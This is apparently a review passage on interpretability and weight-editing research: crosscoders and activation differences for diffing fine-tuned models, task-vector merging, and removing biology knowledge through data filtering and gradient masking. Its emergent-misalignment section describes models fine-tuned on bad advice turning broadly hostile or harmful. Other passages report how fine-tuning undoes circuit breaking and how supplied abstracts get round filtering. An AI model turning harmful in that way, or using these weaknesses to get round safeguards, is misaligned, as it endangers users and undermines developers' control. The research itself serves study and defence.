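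The penalty can remove a weak decoder vector completely. Suppose a feature with strength 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.1 to the base model's, and λ is 0.3. Keeping the base vector at its true length adds 0.03 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.01 to the squared error. Dropping it gives a lower total loss, so the feature gets a Δ of 1 even though both models have it.

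The penalty also does not discourage duplicate features. One shared feature with two decoder vectors incurs the same penalty as two separate features with one vector each, if they fire with the same strength. When both models have a concept, the crosscoder can therefore represent it with a chat-only feature in the chat model and with other features in the base model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

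To detect these errors, they calculated the multiple of each supposed chat-only feature, β, that best fitted each model's activations. The ratio β_base/β_chat is close to zero if only the chat model has the feature and close to one if both models have it equally. They then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, about 100 per token. Weak base vectors are no longer penalised, and duplicates compete for a limited number of places. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the test.

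Many of the chat-only features have clear meanings. Some respond to different kinds of harmful request, and another responds when the user states something false. One is much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?", so it seems to track questions about the model itself. About 40% of them fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

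Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added some of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 features with the highest Δ into two halves. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half only 6%. All the crosscoder's features together closed 78%. Over whole answers, the full set closed 59%, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more, so a list of features doesn't fully describe what chat training changed.

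Even a correctly labelled chat-only feature may not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that the crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that now fires in different situations. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) similarly warns against treating crosscoder features as ground truth. The results are compatible with training mostly reusing what pretraining provided, but they can't establish that it does.

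Crosscoders also tend to make the opposite error, missing features that only one model has. A shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations, so it reduces the loss more. To reduce this bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known differences, their version found more of the features exclusive to one model, but usually produced more false positives. They used it to compare unrelated models, and found a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Strengthening either feature changed the model's answers as expected. These differences could come from any stage of training, since the two models have no common starting point.

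### When features form in pretraining

Researchers can find out whether a feature is new by following it through training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from before the first training step to step 143,000. Each feature has one decoder vector per snapshot, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present in that snapshot.

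Some features already exist in the random starting network and gradually fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peak at widely varying times. Before step 1,000, the model mainly learns how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, which is enough to explain the rapid early fall in its loss. Most feature directions also turn sharply around step 1,000, becoming almost perpendicular to what they were, and then drift more slowly.

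Features that need more context tend to appear later. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token emerged at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that help continue repeated text mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues had another model rate the complexity of 100 features in the smaller Pythia. The correlation between complexity and the time of peak strength was 0.31, so complexity explains only a small part of the timing.

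Once formed, most features persisted through more than 60% of the snapshots. But 20 of the 32 snapshots come from before step 10,000, so 60% of the snapshots is not 60% of training. Ge and colleagues also found that removing a few dozen features could disrupt simple skills such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and that keeping only a few dozen could preserve those skills.

A model can keep forming new features after its accuracy on a task levels off. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed verb agreement in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Early on, the model relied on features for particular word fragments, such as "-ans". Later features responded to whole grammatical categories, and more of these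 appeared between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens even though accuracy hardly changed. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, features for individual languages partly merged into shared ones, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports thresholds in training time and model size at which features for particular subjects appear. Together these studies suggest that a model can reorganise how it performs a skill without a visible change in its test scores. The crosscoder studies mostly covered one middle layer of fairly small models, so they can't show whether the skill also moved between layers.

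### The trace that narrow training leaves

Researchers often create test models by fine-tuning on one narrow subject, such as a set of false facts, because they then know what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that a much simpler method than a crosscoder can reveal the subject. They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with it, and subtracted the activations at a middle layer:

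δ = h_tuned − h_base

They averaged δ over the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. To interpret each average, they inserted it into another prompt designed to make the model name the concept the average represents. They also added a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions.

For a model trained on false advice about baking cakes, the first method produced words such as "Culinary". With the second method, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist led to text about baking. Across the types of test model, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the training data.

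A GPT-5 agent then received these results but was not told what the models had been trained on. The 33 test models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and had learned false facts, harmful advice, a word-guessing game or a preference for cats. With the activation differences and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. It identified the training more precisely in 30% of cases with the differences and in 1% without them.

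Minder, Dumas and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time, without first checking whether they are relevant. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned

where P keeps only the component along δ and I − P keeps everything else. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two of them, Qwen and Llama, also got better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. Gemma did not, but its activations had changed so much that replacing any direction tended to cause damage.

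If overfitting causes the trace, adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data should remove most of it, because constantly representing cakes would then increase the loss on much of the data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. The models also learned the false facts less thoroughly, especially the Llama model. This effect was smaller in the other two models, so the trace is probably a by-product of narrow training rather than the place where a model stores the facts.

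Chat training, which uses varied examples, left little or no trace of this kind, so methods that work on narrowly trained test models may fail on ordinary assistants. The agent could still identify the subject of the narrow training when the researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the original base models, so that the difference also included all the chat training.

### Training a crosscoder on the difference

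Crosscoders had struggled with the same test models, although the simple subtraction worked well. A change caused by narrow training contributes very little to the activations overall, so a crosscoder with a limited number of active features tends to use them for something else. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models:

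L_Δ = ‖(a_tuned − a_base) − (D_tuned − D_base)z‖²

The matrices D hold the decoder vectors, and z holds the strengths of the 80% of dictionary features that are not reserved for shared concepts. The remaining 20% can help rebuild the activations but can't be used to explain the difference. Kassem and colleagues also included answers written by each version of the model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent in the data.

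Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly trained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A method succeeded on a model if it found a feature for which strengthening or weakening changed the trained behaviour, and if the texts that activated the feature most strongly were consistent with that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An older crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. The reported score for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders was four, although the successes listed for one of them add up to five.

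As a further check, Kassem and colleagues compared two copies of the same Llama model. The relative norms all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature looked specific to either copy. This is a fairly easy test, because the difference between identical models is exactly zero. Two models trained on different samples of ordinary text would be a better control.

In a rough comparison, Delta-Crosscoder was about as informative as the activation-difference method for harmful advice and false facts, but less informative for the preference for cats. Detecting narrow training may therefore not require a dictionary, but a dictionary has the advantage of separating several changes. In the models trained on harmful advice, for example, Kassem and colleagues found one feature that increased harmful answers and another that controlled refusals.

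Kassem and colleagues also strengthened the features in the original models. This could make an original model endorse the false baking advice or give harmful answers. They interpret the harmful answers as a sign that the capability was already present but inactive. That is plausible, because many models can imitate harmful characters, but the baking result shows why the test is not conclusive. The feature's direction comes from a crosscoder that was trained partly on the fine-tuned model's activations, so adding it may bring in some of what fine-tuning taught.

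### A small update with wide effects

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from training on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Edward Turner and others then produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. They showed that even rank-one adapters were enough to produce it.

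An adapter in a single layer can also be enough. The online post *emergent misalignment on a budget* reproduced the effect this way in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Steering vectors derived from these adapters only partly reproduced it. A small update can have such wide effects because later layers take what it adds to the residual stream as input, whatever the conversation is about.

Anna Soligo and others (2025) found that models trained on different bad advice represented misalignment along similar directions, and that removing a direction taken from one model reduced misalignment in others. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also use the same components. They used LoRA to train three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on each of the three kinds of bad advice. For each attention head, they copied its output from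 the trained model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activations in the misaligned direction.

Three of the five heads with the largest effect, out of 368 candidates, were the same in all the models. While each model answered questions, Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those from the original model. The table gives the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned, with random heads from the same layers as a comparison.

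| Training data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. This is decent evidence that separate training runs changed behaviour through some of the same components. But the generation test used only nine prompts, and between a quarter and three fifths of the misalignment remained. The adapters changed weights throughout the model, so the experiment doesn't show that training these five heads alone would have produced the effect.

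The shared direction may also depend on similar training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, confirmed that the directions from medical and financial advice were close in an Olmo model, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. Relying on one general direction to suppress misalignment could therefore make the problem worse.

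### Why models learn the broad change

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to be harmful only about medicine. Soligo and others (2026) argue that becoming harmful in general is easier to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 training schedules on one model and one dataset, looking for one that would avoid this general change. None learned the training data equally well while keeping the model better behaved elsewhere. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions.

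Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, attribute the spread of misalignment to overlap between features. If training adds a vector of length 1 along one feature's direction, a second feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the first increases by 0.3. Strengthening the features for a narrow task can therefore strengthen harmful features nearby, even if the training data doesn't require them.

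Restricting the update may also encourage broad changes. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggests that when few parameters are trainable, changing a model's general character may be easier than teaching it a separate skill of writing insecure code. In tests with LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment was highest at around rank 50. This only partly fits the idea, which in its simplest form predicts the most misalignment at the lowest rank. Very small adapters may have been unable to learn the task well enough to show the effect.

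The broad change has limits. Li and colleagues compared the original model's activations on 822 test prompts with its activations on the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts less similar to the training data got less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, so this figure somewhat overstates the relationship, but the pattern appeared in many layers. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning gives the model an evil character that it applies everywhere.

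The form of the training examples matters too. Li and colleagues found that the same content produced about half as much misalignment on average when it was presented as code instead of advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that this misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, the models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned. A developer who appears to have trained the behaviour away may therefore only have taught the model to respond to a superficial property of the training data.

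## Adding a capability by adding a weight difference

If a training stage makes a separable change, it should be possible to take that change from one model and add it to another. The simplest way to try is arithmetic on the weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract a pretrained model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and call the difference a task vector:

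τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

They then edit a model with weights θ by setting

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ sets the strength of the edit and is tuned on held-out examples. A positive λ should transfer the skill and a negative one should weaken it.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" first tested addition on CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, using eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs. Adding the weight differences for two tasks to the pretrained model gave, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tuned models. Adding all eight gave 91.2%. The paper also tested subtraction. It fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting weight difference from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random change to the weights of the same size had no effect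 on either measure, so the direction of the edit mattered.

Ilharco and colleagues also combined vectors by analogy to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp data. They took the vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added the vector for modelling Yelp text and subtracted the vector for modelling Amazon text. In the smallest model they tried, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after training on labelled Yelp reviews.

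In each experiment, all the models started from the same pretrained weights. Otherwise, the same position in a matrix could have unrelated roles in two models, and adding their weights would make little sense.

### When two vectors disagree

Suppose three weights in a base model are 0.50, 0.20 and −0.10. Training on mathematics changes them by +0.06, +0.03 and 0, and training on code changes them by −0.04, 0 and +0.05. Adding both sets of changes to the base model at full strength gives 0.52, 0.23 and −0.05. The second weight now matches the mathematics model and the third matches the code model, but the first matches neither, since it was 0.56 in the mathematics model and 0.46 in the code model. Averaging the two trained models instead gives 0.51 for the first weight and halves the useful changes to the other two.

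Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, try to reduce such conflicts in three steps. They first keep only the largest 20% of the changes in each task vector, because they found that the specialists performed about as well without the rest. For each weight, they then add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative. Finally, they average only the remaining changes with that sign. If we skip the first step in the example, the changes to the first weight add up to +0.02, so TIES keeps the +0.06 from mathematics and discards the −0.04.

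On a set of language tasks, TIES raised the merged accuracy of T5-large from 73.3% with plain addition to 76.9%. The separate specialists averaged 88.8%, and one model trained on all the tasks together reached 88.1%. With fixed settings instead of tuned ones, TIES scored 69.7% on the smaller T5-base, compared with 73.2% for plain addition. Conflicting signs therefore seem to explain only a small part of the accuracy lost in merging.

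### Grafting a few thousand weights

A far smaller share of the changes can be enough for a single task. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, copy selected weights from a fine-tuned model into its pretrained version:

θ_graft = θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

The mask γ has a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The method starts with the weights that moved most in fine-tuning. It then uses gradient descent to add weights to the mask or drop them, so that the grafted model makes fewer errors on the task, without training the weights themselves any further.

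The main tests used RoBERTa-base, an older and fairly small language model, on classification tasks such as judging sentiment. Copying at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, preserved at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task in the larger-data setting. Copying the same number of weights but choosing those that had moved most worked much worse, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

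To compare skills, Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight datasets and found a mask for each. The masks overlapped very little, though slightly more for similar tasks, such as two kinds of sentiment analysis. Copying the weights for one task mostly helped that task and similar ones. Copying the weights for a group of tasks kept around 70% of the group's gains without helping unrelated tasks much.

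This is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce small, fairly separate additions, but the result depends on the optimiser. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. When the researchers trained on a single task with AdamW, a variant of Adam, they found no small graft that worked well unless they also penalised the total movement of the weights. The search for a mask also uses the task's own data and looks only for a sufficient set of weights. Another set might work equally well, so resetting the chosen weights in the fine-tuned model would not necessarily remove the skill.

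### Acting on different inputs

Adding two weight differences can work even when both change exactly the same weights. For example, a rank-one update adds u(v·x) to a matrix's output for input x, and it can change every weight in the matrix. Two such updates don't interfere if each one's v is orthogonal to the other task's inputs, because v·x is then zero.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, generalise this idea to whole networks and call it weight disentanglement. If f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ, two task vectors are disentangled when

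f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + τ_A) for inputs from task A

and likewise for task B, while inputs from neither task get the same output as before. They measured how often CLIP's predictions broke this rule. Violations were rare close to the pretrained weights and became more common when the vectors were scaled beyond their full strength. A randomly initialised network did not have the property at all, so pretraining seems to create it. Image tasks are a favourable case, however, because photographs of digits and satellite images are easy to tell apart. Mathematics and programming prompts share much more.

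Ilharco and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. Their vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, and they suggested that this limits interference. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also treats approximate orthogonality as a critical assumption behind addition. But orthogonal updates can still interfere. For two rank-one updates, the inner product, which is zero when they are orthogonal, is

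(u_A·u_B)(v_A·v_B)

This is zero if u_A and u_B are at right angles, whatever v_A and v_B are. If v_A and v_B are identical, both updates respond to the same inputs, so each adds its output to the other's task. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) makes a more general theoretical argument that orthogonal task vectors can still conflict in the model's behaviour.

### The same weights, in unrelated directions

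Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) were harder to merge than SFT models, even though RL leaves most stored weights the same, so two updates should rarely change the same weights. They used public models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In the two pairs of RL-trained models they compared layer by layer, the updates were nearly orthogonal throughout.

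This is compatible with the earlier finding that separate runs tend to change the same weights, and Wu and colleagues' figures show both. In one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, training visibly changed 14.3% of the weights in one model and 23.3% in the other. If the two sets were unrelated, about 3.3% of all weights would have changed in both models, but 11.5% did. In nearly half of these shared weights, the two changes had opposite signs, as expected if the signs were random. Overlap depends only on which weights changed, whereas cosine similarity also depends on the direction and size of each change. For example, the updates (+0.01, +0.01) and (+0.01, −0.01) change the same two weights but are orthogonal.

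The table shows Wu and colleagues' results from merging this pair and from merging a pair of SFT models from the same base. MATH problems are harder than GSM8K problems.

| Model | RL pair: GSM8K | RL pair: MATH | SFT pair: GSM8K | SFT pair: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 86.0% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| First specialist | 87.3% | 72.5% | 86.8% | 71.5% |
| Second specialist | 90.8% | 80.1% | 86.2% | 45.5% |
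| Averaged weights | 82.4% | 63.0% | 94.2% | 71.9% |
| TIES | 74.9% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| SAR-Merging | 86.6% | 70.8% | not tested | not tested |

Wu and colleagues propose SAR-Merging, which handles weights that two models change in opposite directions by keeping the change from the model whose answers are more sensitive to that weight. It also randomly drops some of the small changes that only one model made, and scales up what remains. This avoided most of the damage, but the merged model was still worse than the better specialist and no better than the base on MATH. Unlike plain averaging, SAR-Merging needs a small set of example problems to measure sensitivity.

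Averaging the two RL specialists produced a model worse than their shared base. Diluting two useful updates could bring performance back towards the base but would not normally push it lower, so combining them seems to have done harm. Wu and colleagues suggest that each run finds its own fragile shortcut, and that averaging puts the activations in a region where neither shortcut works reliably. Their evidence is a two-dimensional projection of activations from the smaller models, which is suggestive but leaves out much of the variation.

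Orthogonality can't fully explain why merging fails, since the vectors that Ilharco and colleagues merged successfully were nearly orthogonal too. Conflicting signs don't explain it either. When Wu and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a coding model, only 1.9% of the weights had changed in opposite directions, about a tenth of the weights that both models had changed. The two models solved 33% and 37% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, but the model made by averaging their weights solved 15%.

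The exact numbers may also be unreliable. After averaging, two different pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models have the same scores to two decimal places on both tests, which looks like an error. The coding model scored 57% on MATH but only 5% on the easier GSM8K, which suggests that the scoring missed many of its answers because of their format. Some of the apparent damage from merging could have the same cause. The advantage of SFT is also uneven, because every method left the smaller SFT pair below its parents' average on MATH.

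### Specialists that merge well

Other RL-trained models have merged successfully. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained five specialists from one SFT model of 4 billion parameters, in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The SFT model averaged 48.0% on nine tests. Merging the specialists with TIES raised the average to 61.0%, almost the same as the 61.2% from reinforcement learning on all five subjects together. Plain averaging, which cuts each update to a fifth of its size, reached only 53.7%. The TIES model outperformed the mathematics specialist on a competition test, 81.2% to 77.7%, but did worse than the coding specialist on one programming test, 60.8% to 65.0%.

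McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, measured the geometry and merged performance of two specialists trained on easier and harder tasks in AppWorld, a test of how well models use simulated apps. About 65% of the changed weights overlapped, partly because both specialists were trained with LoRA on the same matrices. The changes had the same sign 51.9% of the time, and their cosine similarity was 0.06 to 0.10. Random updates of the same shape had a similarity below 0.0001, so the specialists had learned a little in common.

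Merging the two specialists did not visibly lower the success rate. The two merged models solved 14.3% and 15.5% of the tasks, compared with 12.5% and 13.7% for the specialists and 16.1% for a model trained on both sets of tasks. With only 168 test tasks and one run per model, these differences are too small to rank the methods. On a measure that gives partial credit, the merged models scored clearly lower than the jointly trained one, at about 0.45 compared with 0.54.

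The specialist models in these two experiments shared a starting model and a training recipe, whereas Wu and colleagues combined models that different groups had released. This may explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has varied the recipe while holding everything else fixed. It may also matter which part of the weight change is merged. In *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that an RL-trained model kept most of its gains when they reset the singular values of its weight matrices to the base model's. They therefore merge only the changes in the singular directions. In both their tests, this gave the best overall score among methods that need no extra data.

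### Moving reasoning to another model

Merging combines specialists, but a developer may also want to give an existing assistant a skill that someone else has trained. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried this with two public Qwen2.5 models, one trained on GSM8K by SFT and the other by reinforcement learning. They defined

v_reason = θ_RL − θ_SFT

and added this vector to the official instruction-tuned model of the same size. The subtraction is meant to cancel what both models learned about the dataset and leave only what reinforcement learning added.

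Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.1% to 47.7% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 58.9% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model reached 50.0% when the prompt also included "Think step by step", but the comparison does not include the original model with that prompt, so the extra gain may not come from the vector. Most scores on programming and logic tests also rose, although the larger model got slightly worse at science questions. These results come from single runs, and the gains are mostly small.

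Subtracting the vector from the smaller model reduced its GSM8K accuracy to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector contributes strongly to reasoning. The drop shows that the direction matters for the task, but subtracting a vector can damage a skill that the vector doesn't contain. It is also unclear what the vector represents. If the two donor models came from separate training runs, as part of the paper's description suggests, adding the vector also subtracts the SFT update. Some of the gain could then come from reversing the kind of changes SFT makes.

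*RAIN-Merging* (2026) studies the opposite transfer, from an instruction-tuned model to a reasoning model. It reports that plain addition can disrupt the format in which the reasoning model writes out its thinking, even though the main directions of the two task vectors are nearly orthogonal. Its method therefore adds a constraint to protect that format.

### What addition shows about removal

When addition works, each update has much the same effect whether or not the other is present, at least on the tasks tested, so the updates are modular to that extent. But a task vector supplies only part of a skill and relies on abilities the base model already has, as did the thirteen numbers that improved Qwen's mathematics. This is another reason it may be useless in a model with a different starting point.

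A developer who adds two vectors to a base model can later subtract one and get back exactly the base plus the other. Subtraction no longer does this after TIES has discarded some of the changes, and any further training may have built on the vector being removed. Even an exact subtraction doesn't remove abilities the base model already had.

Removing a skill learned in pretraining is harder, because no one has a separate vector for it. The usual substitute is to fine-tune the model further on the unwanted skill and subtract the resulting weight change from the original weights. That vector comes from strengthening the skill, so subtracting it may not reverse how pretraining built the skill. GPT-2 Large produced fewer toxic outputs after such a subtraction, but this doesn't show that the skill was removed, since DPO also made a smaller GPT-2 much less toxic while leaving its toxic neurons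 almost unchanged.

Later work on unlearning also found practical limits. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning and subtraction did not remove all the harmful knowledge from a language model. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes the method as easy to implement but sensitive to its settings. When developers receive removal requests one after another, the damage to the model's other abilities accumulates with repeated subtraction, according to *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026).

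## Building removable capabilities during pretraining

Ordinary pretraining leaves no separate weight change to subtract, so the alternative is to plan a skill's removal before training begins. Developers can leave out the text that teaches the skill, or keep the text but make the model store most of what it learns there in parameters they can later delete. Leaving out the text is simpler, and it sets the standard for the other methods because the model never acquires the knowledge.

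### Leaving out the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some with and some without documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two blocklisted terms. A milder version used a small classifier to put harmless documents back during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

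The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of related scientific text. This was over ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training protections the team tested could withstand. One such protection, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

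However, a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

Filtering also removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer who wants five versions of a model with different knowledge has to pretrain five models. Filtering works only if the developer can find the dangerous text among hundreds of millions of documents. By 2025 several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

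### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to keep the dangerous text in the training data while controlling where the model learns from it. Gradient routing leaves the model's prediction alone but multiplies the gradients, which carry the error back through the network, by masks that depend on the example. If g_v is the gradient that reaches component v, then

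g_v = Σ α_vu · g_u · ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers every component u that receives v's output, ∂u/∂v is how strongly v affects u, and α_vu is the mask on that connection. Setting every mask to 1 gives ordinary training. A mask of 0 blocks the gradient, so the example can't change any weights through that connection. If a developer blocks every route except the one to a chosen group of neurons, only those neurons learn from the example, and the developer can delete them after training.

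Cloud and colleagues tried this on a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed their gradients to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers. After training, they deleted those neurons and repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general web text. They then tested whether it would relearn virology from two examples of hazardous-biology text. The table shows the loss at each stage (higher means worse predictions).

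| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons harmed the model's performance on general text at least as much as on biology, so the neurons were not modular at that point. The harm was greater on biology only after the repair, when the loss was 0.182 higher than before deletion on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on general text. The probability the model gave to the correct next token was therefore typically about 17% lower on hazardous biology and 3% lower on general text.

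The effect was almost as large when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 chosen tokens out of the test, which suggests that the neurons held more than the ability to predict those words. But two examples make a very weak relearning test, and a 17% reduction is far from removing the subject completely.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which trains the model from the start to work without the parameters that will be deleted. Before training, the developer reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. Each piece of text then gets one of three treatments, depending on its label. If the unwanted subject is biology, the treatments are as follows.

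| Training text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Confidently labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The model has already been trained to predict text on other subjects with these parameters at zero, so deleting them should do less general damage.

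Cloud and colleagues' masks blocked gradients as they passed through the activations, which disturbed the updates to other parts of the network and still let the unwanted text change some shared weights. SGTM instead calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those for weights that a training example is not allowed to change.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. They labelled the text with Wikipedia's topic classifier, and about 3.7% of it counted as biology. They treated 10% of the non-biology text as confidently labelled and the rest as unlabelled.

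They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A figure of 95%, for example, means an ordinary model would have needed only 5% of the computation.

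| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and the environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. On general knowledge, it lost the equivalent of 5% of its training computation in this analysis, though Shilov and colleagues also report 6%. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained with the same amount of computation on a corpus with less biology.

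At any given loss on general knowledge, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter, so Shilov and colleagues conclude that it offers a better trade-off. But a developer with a fixed budget would compare the finished models, and of these, the weakly filtered model has better general knowledge and has nearly as much biology removed. SGTM's advantage would matter more if the biology that the filter misses were enough to teach a dangerous skill. This is plausible for large models, but this experiment could not measure it.

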